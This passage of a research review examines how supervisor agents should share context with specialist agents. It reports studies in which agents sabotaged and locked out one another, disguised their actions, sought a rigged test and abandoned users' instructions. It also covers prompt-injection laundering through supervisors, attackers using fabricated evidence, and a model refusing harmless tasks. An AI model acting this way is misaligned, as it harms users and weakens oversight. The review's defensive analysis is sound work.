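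Most subtasks involve no such contest. For example, the lawyer gains nothing at the security reviewer's expense by learning that the links need no login. The losses in the market experiments came from agents instructed to put their own gains first, so those losses are a poor reason to hide facts from specialists working towards the same result. Erdogan and colleagues call for further tests before anyone applies the findings to coding or planning systems.

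The researchers also gave the mediator the true values, whereas a supervisor may have to rely on what specialists report, and a specialist competing for tool calls could exaggerate its needs. Yang and Nyarko's timing suggests that a supervisor could partly remedy this by settling each specialist's allowance before asking what it could spare. The negotiating agents could also refuse a bad proposal. Specialists usually have to accept their assignments, so a supervisor that misjudges their needs doesn't get a refusal to warn it.

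### A controller that adjusts what agents see

A supervisor could instead leave the decisions to the agents and change what they know as the work goes on. Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Information Modulation*, describe a controller that learns to do this. An earlier version, which Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2024) presented in *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation*, worked as follows:

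1. Twenty agents, all running on Llama 3 70B, form a random network in which any two have a 25% chance of being linked.
2. For 20 rounds, each agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with every agent it is linked to. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If only one does, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. If neither does, each gets 1.
3. After the first round, the controller decides what to show each agent. It can show the last moves in that pairing, the last moves plus both players' long-run records of cooperation, or the last moves plus the records of the agent and all its neighbours.
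4. The agents choose their own moves, and the points for each outcome never change.
5. The controller's reward is the total score of all the agents. One small neural network chooses what to disclose, and a second estimates the long-run total that will follow, which helps the first improve.

Chen and colleagues compared the controller with three fixed policies, using ten runs of each:

| What agents saw | Average cooperation | Cooperation in the last round |
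| :- | :- | :- |
| The controller's choice | 88% | 100% |
| Last moves and the neighbourhood's record | 76% | 88% |
| Last moves only | 62% | 80% |
| Last moves and both players' records | 11% | 4% |

The worst policy gave agents more information than the one that showed only the last moves. Agents cooperated about half the time at first, which led to a lot of early retaliation and left many of them with poor records. In separate tests of single decisions, an agent always cooperated if it saw only that both players had cooperated last time, but never did if it also saw that it and its neighbours had rarely cooperated before. Showing agents a poor record can therefore lead them to keep refusing to cooperate.

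Heydari (2026) reports in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* that the controller learned to sometimes show agents only their latest moves early on. As cooperation grew, it mostly showed them the neighbourhood's record, which by then encouraged them to keep cooperating. Heydari, who helped design the controller, points out that the comparison with fixed policies doesn't isolate the value of responding to events. A schedule set in advance, such as hiding the records for five rounds and then showing them, might do as well.

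The agents were also very sensitive to wording. They always defected on the first move, but when one sentence was added to the opening prompt, they cooperated on that move about half the time. When Chen and colleagues gave records as percentages, agents changed their behavior abruptly at thresholds such as 70%, so the researchers replaced the numbers with "rarely", "sometimes" and "often". A newer model might respond differently to the same disclosures.

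All twenty agents were copies of one model, so a poor record mostly reflected an unlucky start, and hiding it gave an agent a chance to recover. But if a specialist had a poor record because its work was unreliable, hiding the record would leave other agents relying on results they ought to check.

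## Experiments on specialists unaware of a supervisor or of one another

A specialist that starts with a fresh context may not know who wrote its brief, what the result is for, or who else is changing the same files. It can then miss a conflict or be unable to object to one, even if it has every fact it needs for its own subtask.

### Visible and hidden supervisors

Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, tested whether it matters that agents know who is directing them. The study had 365 runs, each with five agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in three kinds of group:

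- **Visible leader:** one agent led the team and shared summaries under its own name.
- **Hidden supervisor:** one agent coordinated the team, but its summaries reached the others as notices that "team policy has been updated". The others' prompts called them equal members.
- **No leader:** all five agents were equals.

In 180 of the runs, the agents played residents of a building whose automated management made increasingly abusive demands, the last of which was that they choose someone to expel into freezing weather. Agents could speak publicly, whisper to one another or write a private monologue.

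Fukui's "dissociation index" rises with the share of private monologue and the number of protective keywords, and falls with the number of sexual keywords. Among groups given long ethical instructions, it averaged 0.65 with a hidden supervisor, −0.34 with a visible leader and −0.08 with no leader. The hidden-supervisor and visible-leader groups differed by 0.98 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.48 to 1.55.

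The separate counts for these groups are easier to interpret:

| Measure | Visible leader | Hidden supervisor | No leader |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Private share of the leader's or supervisor's actions | 21.5% | 43.7% | |
| Private share of the other agents' actions | 5.4% | 11.2% | 6.1% |
| Protective keywords per other agent | 26.1 | 24.0 | 30.7 |
| Words of public speech per other agent | 1,238 | 1,143 | 1,336 |

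The results give little support to the title's claim about protective behavior. Agents with a hidden supervisor used fewer protective keywords than agents with no leader, but most of that drop also occurred with a visible leader. The agents with a hidden supervisor also spoke less in public, which may explain the rest. The index, the study's main measure, counts protective keywords as a sign of dissociation, so a group that uses fewer of them looks healthier.

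The largest effect was in private monologue, where the hidden supervisor and its own workers differed by 3.56 standard deviations. But the supervisor had been told in its prompt that the others couldn't directly see its statements, so it had little reason to speak publicly. If all the agents acted about equally often, the supervisor alone accounts for roughly half of the extra monologue in groups with a hidden supervisor.

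The workers' increase was smaller, at 0.50 standard deviations above agents with no leader. They also received unexplained policy notices in a story about coercion by an automated system, which might make any reader wary. The experiment therefore changed the wording of messages as well as the supervisor's visibility.

The other 185 runs used a more ordinary task, reviewing a software specification. In 125 of them, Fukui had planted three faults in the specification: a contradiction, a security flaw and a hard-to-find privacy setting. The groups missed only three of the 375 planted faults, two with a visible leader and one with a hidden supervisor. Hiding the supervisor had no measurable effect on the work, although the task may have been too easy to reveal one. The keyword scoring was also loose, since it recorded at least one match in each of the 60 reviews of a specification with no planted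 faults.

A small pilot with Llama 3.3 70B had much worse results. The share of runs that found any fault fell from 89% to 11% over three rounds, but these 26 runs don't separate hidden supervisors from visible ones.

Fukui says the study's most serious measurement weakness is that humans did not systematically check the keyword measures. The role-play shows that Sonnet 4.5 writes differently when prompts describe authority differently, but it is weak evidence that specialists doing normal work need to know about their supervisor.

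### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In the August 2026 study that included the hidden-profile test, Anthropic also gave three agents conflicting orders without telling them about one another. The agents were copies of the same Claude model, each on its own machine. All three had to convert the same Python program, on a fourth machine, but each had to convert it to a different language. Anthropic watched them for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

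When the agents noticed that something was undoing their work, they quickly assumed that other agents were obstructing them on purpose. All the models tested sabotaged the other agents and tried to protect their own changes, although no outside attacker was involved. Some agents locked others out or disguised what they were doing.

Anthropic classified an episode as settled by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, and 98% of Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce.

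An episode counts as a truce based only on how it ended. In some Mythos 5 episodes, one agent first won by force, then reversed its actions and made peace. Anthropic points out that more capable models can also take forceful action sooner.

In many of the successful episodes, the agents explained their conflicting orders, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a performance contest between the three languages. The Rust agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but favor its own version. The losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions, so the agents peacefully made a choice that belonged to their users.

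It is also unclear how widely the result applies. A LessWrong post about Anthropic's study raises the question of whether the truces emerged on their own or because the models were deliberately trained to cooperate. If training produced the truces, equally capable models from other developers might not make them.

### Missing facts and incompatible goals

The hostility came at least partly from missing information, because the agents mistook conflicting orders for malice. Many of them stopped fighting once they understood the others' instructions. But more information couldn't have reconciled the orders, which required one program to end up in three different languages. Anthropic doesn't report a comparison in which the agents knew about one another from the start, so the experiment can't show how much of the fighting a better brief would have prevented.

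*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of missing information because both agents' requests could be met. For example, one request might be for sorting that ignores capitalization, and the other for sorting in descending order. Each agent might rewrite the same line in a way that breaks the other's version, although a single line could do both.

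The study tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 pairs of requests that clashed in this way and 35 pairs that only required the agents to agree on how their code would connect. The table shows how often the final code met both requests, and the cost for the clashing pairs relative to one agent doing everything.

| Arrangement | Clashing requests | Connecting code | Cost |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Neither agent knows about the other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
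| Each knows that another agent is at work | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| They can also exchange messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| They can exchange messages and see each other's requests | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |
| A supervisor with both requests briefs two specialists | 58% | 77% | 1.58 |
| One agent does both | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |

When the two requests clashed, one agent given both succeeded 23 more times than two agents that didn't know about each other. Giving each agent the other's request recovered 20 of those 23 successes. Telling them only that another agent existed recovered five, which could be due to chance. In six setups with open-weight models, average success was 19% whether or not the agents knew that another agent existed. It rose to 48% when they saw the other's request.

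Some of that gain may have come from a change of goal, because agents that saw both requests were also told to communicate and solve both problems together. In 15% of these conversations with Opus, one agent did all the work and the other withdrew.

An agent that can't see the other agent's request often has no sign that anything is wrong. When agents worked in parallel and failed on a pair of clashing requests, each agent's code passed its own tests in 58% of cases, so both could honestly report success to a supervisor.

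Partial information sometimes made things worse. Mediratta and colleagues also had agents work one after the other on the same code. When agents could see the history of earlier edits, they overwrote the previous agent's work in 30% of handoffs, compared with 15% when they saw only the current code. The transcripts suggest that agents often compared the earlier edits with their own request and mistook them for failed attempts to carry it out. Like the agents in Anthropic's experiment, they could see that someone else had changed the code but didn't know why.

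A supervisor doesn't automatically prevent these problems. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a case in which one specialist wrote code that returned file permissions as a number, while another wrote tests that expected text. In another case, one specialist replaced a shared file, and the other unknowingly kept working with the wrong version. The specialists in each pair worked under the same main agent, but the first pair had no agreement about the interface between the code and the tests, and the second had none about the shared file.

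### Losing the ability to object

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) suggests that a specialist shown only part of a job may be unable to tell that the whole job is harmful. Even when a specialist sees a problem, its objection helps only if another agent acts on it.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks where a business goal conflicted with ethical limits. Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on the ethical measures. On the ten consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale, or 2.27 points higher excluding refusals.

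In the consulting teams, agents with broad roles raised concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering those concerns. Some agents ignored emails from colleagues who objected, then stopped including those colleagues. The agent writing the final proposal was therefore less likely to refuse the request.

Agents can also fail to object because none of them sees the contradiction. In one software run, the team had to build a news recommender that attracted readers while limiting misinformation. One agent wrote documentation saying that the recommender would limit misinformation, while another wrote ranking code that favored it. Neither saw the other's work. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's top 50 articles, compared with 20% for a single agent.

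These explanations come from reading transcripts, because Shen and colleagues didn't vary how much each agent knew about the whole task. The choice of model also mattered. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on the consulting tasks but stayed at 0.14 on the news task. Better models may sometimes notice what a narrow brief leaves out, but a supervisor can't rely on them to do so.

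### Telling specialists more and letting them object

One remedy is to tell specialists the purpose of the work. None of these experiments isolates the effect of doing so, but a test of single agents suggests that it matters where a warning appears. *SEAM* (2026) found that agents refused to cause a harm when someone stated it, but went ahead when evidence of it appeared only on the screen.

In three versions of that test, a DeepSeek model always reached the page with the decisive fact before acting, but it still took the harmful action in 39% to 87% of runs. When the fact was in an extra email, the model almost never opened the email, and it took the harmful action in more than 90% of runs. In the release case, the supervisor should therefore tell the security reviewer that the files contain bank details, even if the reviewer could find this in a shared folder.

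Mediratta and colleagues found that naming the other agents helped little unless the agents also knew what the others were trying to do. A message channel wasn't enough either. Agents using Opus never read about a third of their messages, and they read fewer than a quarter before they began editing.

When the agents had both requests, they succeeded 61% of the time if they agreed on who would edit the disputed code and 29% of the time if they didn't. Agreement might also be more likely on easier tasks, so the difference doesn't prove that assigning an owner helps. But a supervisor can name an owner in each brief with almost no extra work. It could also have the specialists work in turn, which raised Opus's success on clashing requests from 16% to 54% at about the same cost as working in parallel.

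A third remedy is to let specialists question the brief. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* tested this directly, with good results. But its prompt encourages specialists to pause when they meet obstacles they can't resolve themselves. It doesn't encourage a specialist to pause when it can finish its subtask but the result would break another specialist's work or harm someone.

Agents may also fail to ask for clarification when they have the option. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that they rarely asked when the limits on a task were unclear, and that the estimated gains in compliance were small. It recommends stating in advance which data an agent may use, which actions it may take and which changes need approval, but didn't test that advice.

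An objection also needs someone who has to deal with it. Shen and colleagues say that simple review steps didn't close the ethics gap, but they give no figures. A stricter rule would require the supervisor to resolve each objection or pass it on to the user. None of these experiments tested that rule. It would have suited Anthropic's three agents, because a human could have settled their dispute by choosing a language.

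## Security and privacy tests of restricted access

Leaving facts out of a specialist's brief can protect the system as well as help the specialist focus. A specialist can't leak a contract it never received, and hostile text that reaches one isolated agent has fewer ways to spread. Tests support both points, but they show that restriction shifts much of the risk to the supervisor, which still sees everything and decides what the specialists see.

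### One planted instruction, two release reviews

A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent follows it as an instruction. Suppose the tester in the release case reads customer bug reports, and one contains a hidden request to send the largest customer's contract to an outside address.

In an open version of the review, every agent has the full record and every tool. The tester has the contract and can send email, so it can immediately carry out the request in the bug report. Even if the tester ignores it, the security reviewer and the lawyer also receive the report, and either might obey the request.

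In a restricted version, the tester has the bug reports and a program for running tests, but no contract and no email. The most it can do for the attacker is quote the planted text in its report. The supervisor might then copy the quotation into a brief for another specialist that has the contract and writes to customers. That specialist would have good reason to obey it, since its instructions normally come from its briefs. Restriction therefore leaves the attacker one route, through the supervisor, instead of several.

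In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested a supervisor, running on GPT-5.2, that asked a database specialist for information about job applicants and gave a summary to a specialist that sends messages. Text planted in the database ended up in the supervisor's brief to the message specialist. The message specialist then emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent had its own defence against prompt injection. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the problem boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next.

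### Dividing up a private task

Private information can also leak without an attacker. In *1-2-3 Check*, Li, Sun and colleagues tested whether dividing a task among agents makes this less likely. In the ConfAIde benchmark, a model summarises a meeting at which people discussed a secret about someone who joined later. The summary must omit the secret but keep the public information. In the three-agent version, one agent lists what happened, a checker classifies each item as private or public, and a writer produces the summary.

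Li, Sun and colleagues report that, with GPT-4o, leakage fell by 18 percentage points on ConfAIde, from 23.0% to 5.0%, and by 19 points on PrivacyLens, which tests emails and similar actions. On PrivacyLens, the three-agent versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 protected private information 15 to 19 points more often, with almost no loss of helpfulness.

The ConfAIde results depended heavily on what the writer received:

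| Arrangement | GPT-4o: leaks secret | GPT-4o: omits public facts | Llama 3.1 70B: leaks secret | Llama 3.1 70B: omits public facts |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Single agent | 23.0% | 12.0% | 29.5% | 23.5% |
| Single agent told to follow the same steps | 2.0% | 32.5% | 3.0% | 27.5% |
| Writer gets all items with privacy labels, and the transcript | 5.0% | 20.0% | 24.0% | 23.5% |
| Writer gets public items and the transcript | 15.0% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
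| Writer gets all items with privacy labels, no transcript | 8.5% | 10.0% | 13.0% | 23.5% |
| Writer gets public items only, no transcript | 15.0% | 8.5% | 9.0% | 26.0% |

The 18-point drop is weak evidence that withholding information reduces leaks, because the GPT-4o writer that leaked least could see everything, including the secret, and had labels showing what was private. A single agent that followed the same steps leaked even less, but it left out public facts about a third of the time.

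The last row shows how early mistakes spread. The writer saw only the items the checker had passed as public, yet 15% of GPT-4o's summaries and 9% of Llama's still leaked the secret. The checker had presumably let those secrets through, and the writer had no transcript to compare them with. Giving the writer the transcript cut Llama's leak rate from 9% to 3% and reduced its omissions, but did not change GPT-4o's leak rate.

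The checker's quality also matters. In a separate analysis of each stage, private information remained after checking in 33.0% of cases with GPT-4o and 79.5% with Llama. These figures don't match the final leak rates in the table, so the comparison between the models is more useful than the exact numbers. Li, Sun and colleagues suggest using a strong model as the checker.

### Leaks in messages that users never see

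A newer benchmark, *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), also counts leaks in the messages between agents. It ran 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A typical scenario had 29 sensitive facts, but the task required only three. Each model did the work once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with a worker.

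| Where an unnecessary sensitive fact appeared | Single agent | Coordinator and worker |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Splitting the work among agents made the final answers safer, but the agents sent each other far more information than necessary. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent produced a harmless appointment confirmation after sending another agent the patient's entire medical record. Oversharing was about as common without an attacker as with one, so most of it came from ordinary delegation.

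In tests by El Yagoubi and colleagues, checking only final answers would miss about 60% of the runs with a leak. They write that it misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is a share of all runs. They count any unneeded fact that one agent sends another as a leak, even if no outsider sees it. The figures for leaks between agents therefore measure how much an attacker could find, or how much could end up in a log, rather than actual harm.

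In a smaller test without attackers, telling the agents to protect privacy cut leaks in final answers from 48% to 19%, but internal leaks only from 31% to 29%. Software that removed unneeded facts from messages and memory reduced internal leaks much more, from 31.5% to 2.4% over 120 scenarios, but task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of the additional failures were on tasks that required agents to share data legitimately.

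That is a fairly small loss, but the software relied on human experts who had already decided which facts each task required, whereas a real supervisor has to guess.

### Specialists that talk their way into other tasks

A supervisor can enforce restrictions only if it soundly decides which agents should receive what information. In *The Show-Up Attack*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a malicious specialist could persuade its supervisor to involve it in tasks outside its role. They were considering systems such as phone assistants that coordinate apps from many companies, where each company might gain from seeing more of the user's activity.

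Their simulated system had one supervisor and nine specialists, for services such as messages, payments and web browsing. The researchers decided in advance which specialists each of 188 tasks required. The attacker got one chance to influence the supervisor, during a task that was properly its own. The attack succeeded on a later task if the supervisor consulted the attacker or sent the work through it unnecessarily. The table shows the success rates when the attacker ran on Qwen3.8-Flash:

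| Supervisor | Attacker uses only its own messages | Attacker also uses other agents |
| :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 73% | 67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 63% | 62% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 58% | 59% |
| Kimi-K3 | 56% | 51% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 39% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32% | 33% |

GPT-5.6-Sol was the most vulnerable supervisor, and one tactic succeeded against it 93% of the time. When the attacker used only its own messages, the supervisor usually handed it the whole task, and the attacker then briefed the other specialists itself. This let the attacker see requests and results that the system's design should have kept from it, even though its list of tools hadn't changed.

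False evidence was often more persuasive than a bare claim. When every agent ran on Gemini-3.6-Flash, unsupported claims succeeded 16% of the time, while claims with fabricated support succeeded between 79% and 99%. Attacks could also keep succeeding after the attacker stopped sending malicious messages. In one sequence of 100 tasks, the attacker sent its last such message during task 63, but its success rate kept rising and peaked at about 67% near task 80 because its claims remained in the supervisor's memory.

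Zhang and colleagues tested several defences. Warning GPT-5.6-Sol in its prompt not to accept other agents' claims of authority cut the success rate of unsupported claims from 83% to 26%. The warning had little effect on one kind of false evidence and made another kind slightly more effective. Giving models more time to reason didn't help consistently.

They also forced all task assignments to go through the supervisor. This stopped the attacker from taking over tasks directly in one type of attack, but the supervisor still consulted the attacker more than 85% of the time, so the attacker kept its influence over the supervisor.

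### Trusting a label over the evidence

A supervisor can also trust the wrong specialist because of its label. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 1,890 tasks in which a supervisor could consult four specialists. One had a risky goal, such as following a malicious instruction, and the other three acted in the user's interest. The supervisor saw labels that could give each specialist's model, its tier (top or cheaper) or whether it came from the supervisor's own model family. Some labels were false.

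The study tested eight supervisor models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, with up to three kinds of agent software. When one specialist gave risky advice and another contradicted it, the supervisor still acted on the risky advice in 72.0% of cases on average, with rates from 48% to 100% across the 16 combinations of model and software. This failure is serious but fairly rare in these tests, since Mao and colleagues list 760 runs of this kind out of 27,826.

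Supervisors obtained the risky specialist's response in 25.9% of tasks when family labels were truthful and in 74.6% when the labels were reversed. The increase may not be due entirely to the labels, because the models behind them also changed in the paper's worked examples.

Consulting more specialists didn't solve the problem. When supervisors consulted all four specialists and one recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. The timing of the supervisor's correction mattered more, as the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks when the supervisor corrected its plan before the first action, compared with 56.5% when it did so afterwards.

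Mao and colleagues tested three defences with Minimax-M3 as the supervisor. Hiding the labels helped most consistently, improving 20 of 24 measurements. But those measurements cover many aspects of the supervisor's behaviour, and the scores for harm at the end of the task are less encouraging (higher is worse):

| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
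| Hide the labels | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Prove the labels are genuine | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Require a check before acting | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Hiding labels reduced final harm with only one of the three programs. Proving that labels were genuine increased final harm with all three, probably because the supervisor gave even more weight to labels it could verify. A genuine label shows which model a specialist runs on, but not whether the specialist has read something malicious.

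### The supervisor as a single point of failure

Both attacks exploit a weakness of central control. Isolation keeps a compromised specialist away from the others, but it also means that only the supervisor can compare their reports. If the supervisor accepts the wrong report, the other specialists may not have enough information to detect the mistake. The supervisor also holds every secret left out of the specialists' short briefs, so misleading it can be more useful to an attacker than taking over any specialist.

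A more capable supervisor may still be misled. Newer models were generally better at discounting a lying scout in Anthropic's test, but GPT-5.6-Sol was the easiest supervisor to mislead in the Show-Up study. A safer approach is to take some decisions away from the model. For example, ordinary software could hold a fixed list of who may receive the contract, so that no report could lead the supervisor to send it to the tester. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that systems need explicit ways to enforce each agent's authority, though they didn't test a fixed list.

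### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control is a more flexible way to enforce such limits. The software records where each piece of data came from and blocks any use that its policy forbids. CaMeL applies this to a single agent. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, one model writes a plan using only the user's request, and a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material. A program carries out the plan and checks every tool call. Planted text can change the contents of a summary, but it can't add a step to the plan.

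All three of Peters-Gill and colleagues' agents were running CaMeL when the applicants' details escaped. The database specialist and the supervisor correctly treated the records as untrusted. But the supervisor's program put the summary inside the next brief, and the message specialist trusted the entire brief. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, separates instructions from data at every handoff:

1. The supervisor's planning model writes a program from the user's request, before any specialist has reported.
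2. When the program calls a specialist, it sends an instruction in plain English. Anything taken from earlier results goes in a separate set of named values.
3. The software that runs the program tracks the source of every value. It doesn't allow an instruction that depends on the output of any tool.
4. The specialist's planning model reads the instruction but not the contents of the values. It writes its own program, which can use a value by name, for example as the body of an email.
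5. Each value keeps the record of its source as it moves between agents. A policy could then stop every specialist from sending text from the contract outside the company.

In the release review, the next specialist would receive the tester's quotation from the bug report as a sealed value. The specialist could forward it, but its planning model would never process it as an instruction.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 949 attacks each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none succeeded with multi-CaMeL. Most of the attacks that succeeded without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. However, the researchers note that stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in a large public test.

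### The cost in completed tasks

The protection considerably reduces the number of tasks the models complete. The table shows how many tasks each model completed when there was no attack. AssetOpsBench covers industrial equipment, and MultiAgentDojo covers office work, banking, messaging and travel.

| Model | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | AssetOpsBench: multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo: no CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo: multi-CaMeL |
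| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 7.2% |

With restricted access, GPT-5.5 completed 20 fewer of the 97 MultiAgentDojo tasks, and it already resisted the attacks that the restriction protects against. Peters-Gill and colleagues nonetheless describe the loss in performance as modest for the strongest models. Fable 5 refused many of the tasks even when they were harmless, but on the 45 it didn't refuse, its success rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

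CaMeL itself causes most of the drop in success. On AssetOpsBench, running it separately in each agent lowered success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and separating instructions from data lowered it by another 3.2. The main reason is that the planning model fixes its program before it sees any results. In the release case, it couldn't decide to ask the lawyer after reading that the links need no login. It would have to anticipate that possibility and include the step from the start. The defence therefore restricts the supervisor's information as well as the specialists'.

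Completed tasks may also be less useful than they appear. In one published run, which the researchers present as a success, the user asked for feedback on two people's websites. The supervisor's program praised one site's "clean design" in a message written before it had fetched either page.

The tests also had no policies on where data could go, so they measured only whether attackers could add actions. Planted text could still change the contents of a message or determine which branch of an existing plan the program followed. Adding policies might reduce these risks but would probably also block some legitimate work.

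Every agent also has to follow the same rules, which is difficult when the agents belong to different companies. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that an organisation can impose controls on its own agents but needs shared rules once they work with other organisations' agents.

### A cheaper check with weaker guarantees

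*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) takes a less strict approach. The system labels sensitive data and risky actions, and keeps the labels attached as agents summarise, rewrite and forward material. It holds back actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email, until it has checked the whole chain of work. It blocks the message if confidential data would leave the company without authorisation.

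With SafeFlow, the share of successful attacks across four benchmarks fell from 69.3% to 12.7%. Completion of harmless tasks fell from about 95% to 91%, a much smaller drop than multi-CaMeL's. The two systems' results aren't directly comparable, because they were tested on different attacks and tasks. SafeFlow relies on language models to assign some labels and reconstruct what happened, so it can miss things. When attackers tried to hide the connections between steps, their success rate rose to 22.7%.

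A system can keep its specialists' briefs short, but the software that checks their work needs a much fuller record. One specialist might retrieve a password, another rewrite it and a third send it out, each seeing only an ordinary subtask. With only local information, the software reconstructed the path from sensitive data to risky action in 63.5% of harmful cases, and 25.4% of attacks succeeded. With all upstream information, it reconstructed 89.2% of the paths, and 12.4% of attacks succeeded.

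Data is harder to follow through that record when language models process it than when ordinary programs do. Cai and Wen (2026) argue in *Ghost in the Agent* that tracking has to cover paraphrases, memories that last between sessions, and influence on an agent's decisions. If a specialist reads the contract and reports only "don't ship", its answer reveals something about the contract's contents even though it copies none of the text.

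## What deployed systems show

Companies that run supervisor systems in their own products have published advice about what each agent should see. Their jobs are much longer than those in the controlled tests of context levels, but the companies rarely change one thing at a time.

### The disagreement of June 2025

In June 2025, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published "Don't Build Multi-Agents", by its co-founder Walden Yan. A day later, Anthropic published apparently opposite advice in a description of its Research feature, in which a lead agent sends out specialist agents to search in parallel.

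Yan's objection was that agents with partial context make decisions that clash. LangChain (2025) quotes the central principle: "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results." An agent writing code makes many small choices about style and unusual cases that it never reports. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), an account of a later session with Yan, uses the example of copying the game Flappy Bird. If one specialist draws the scenery and another draws the bird, each might do a reasonable job, yet the results could look like they came from different games. Cognition's advice was to share as much context as possible, which is easiest when one agent does all the work.

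In passages that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic reports that a team of Claude Sonnet 4 specialists led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found them by dividing up the search, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

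The team also used far more computation. Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic attributed most of the benefit of teams to the extra tokens. Teams often lost their advantage in the matched-budget comparisons, so the 90.2% figure is weak evidence that separate contexts would help when both use the same amount of computation.

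At first, Anthropic's lead agent gave specialists briefs that were too short, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One specialist looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic concluded that each brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on the task. Early agents also distracted one another with constant updates.

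### Reading tasks and writing tasks

LangChain argued that Anthropic and Cognition disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggested, because Anthropic's specialists mostly read and Cognition's mostly wrote. A supervisor can compare the reports of two specialists that read different sources and reached conflicting conclusions. But if they write code based on conflicting assumptions, the conflict is already in the product, and somebody has to find it and redo the work.

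In the release case, the tester, the security reviewer and the lawyer can safely work at the same time because they only read. Specialists fixing the export feature at the same time could make conflicting changes. For example, one might add a login page to the download links while another replaced the links with email attachments.

In Anthropic's design, specialist agents gathered the material in parallel, but one agent wrote the whole final report. Anthropic also acknowledged that teams of agents were a poor fit for work in which every agent needs the same context or the parts depend heavily on one another. It gave coding as an example of work with fewer parts that agents can do in parallel.

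### Cognition's later system

By April 2026, Cognition was using teams of agents too. Cognition (2026) announced that it had built "a few specific flows" for them into Devin, and Yan published a follow-up called "Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working". According to ZenML's summary of that article, *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), Cognition's main rule is that only one agent should make changes while the others advise.

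Advisers see different information depending on their jobs. Cognition gives its code reviewer none of the conversation from Devin, its coding agent. The reviewer starts from the code changes and looks up anything else it needs. It finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin proposes, and about 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors and security flaws. Cognition credits the clean context for these results because the reviewer has less to read after a job that may have taken hours, and it can question the result of a bad user instruction because it never saw the instruction.

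The coding agent then uses its fuller knowledge to decide which of the reviewer's findings to act on. This stops the two agents from looping or undoing something the user wanted. But it could cancel part of the benefit of restricting the reviewer's information. If the user had asked for links that work without a login, the reviewer might correctly object, and the coding agent might dismiss the objection because it knew about the request.

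The bug counts show that the review finds real problems, but not how much the clean context helps. Measuring this would require a second reviewer to check the same code after reading the whole conversation.

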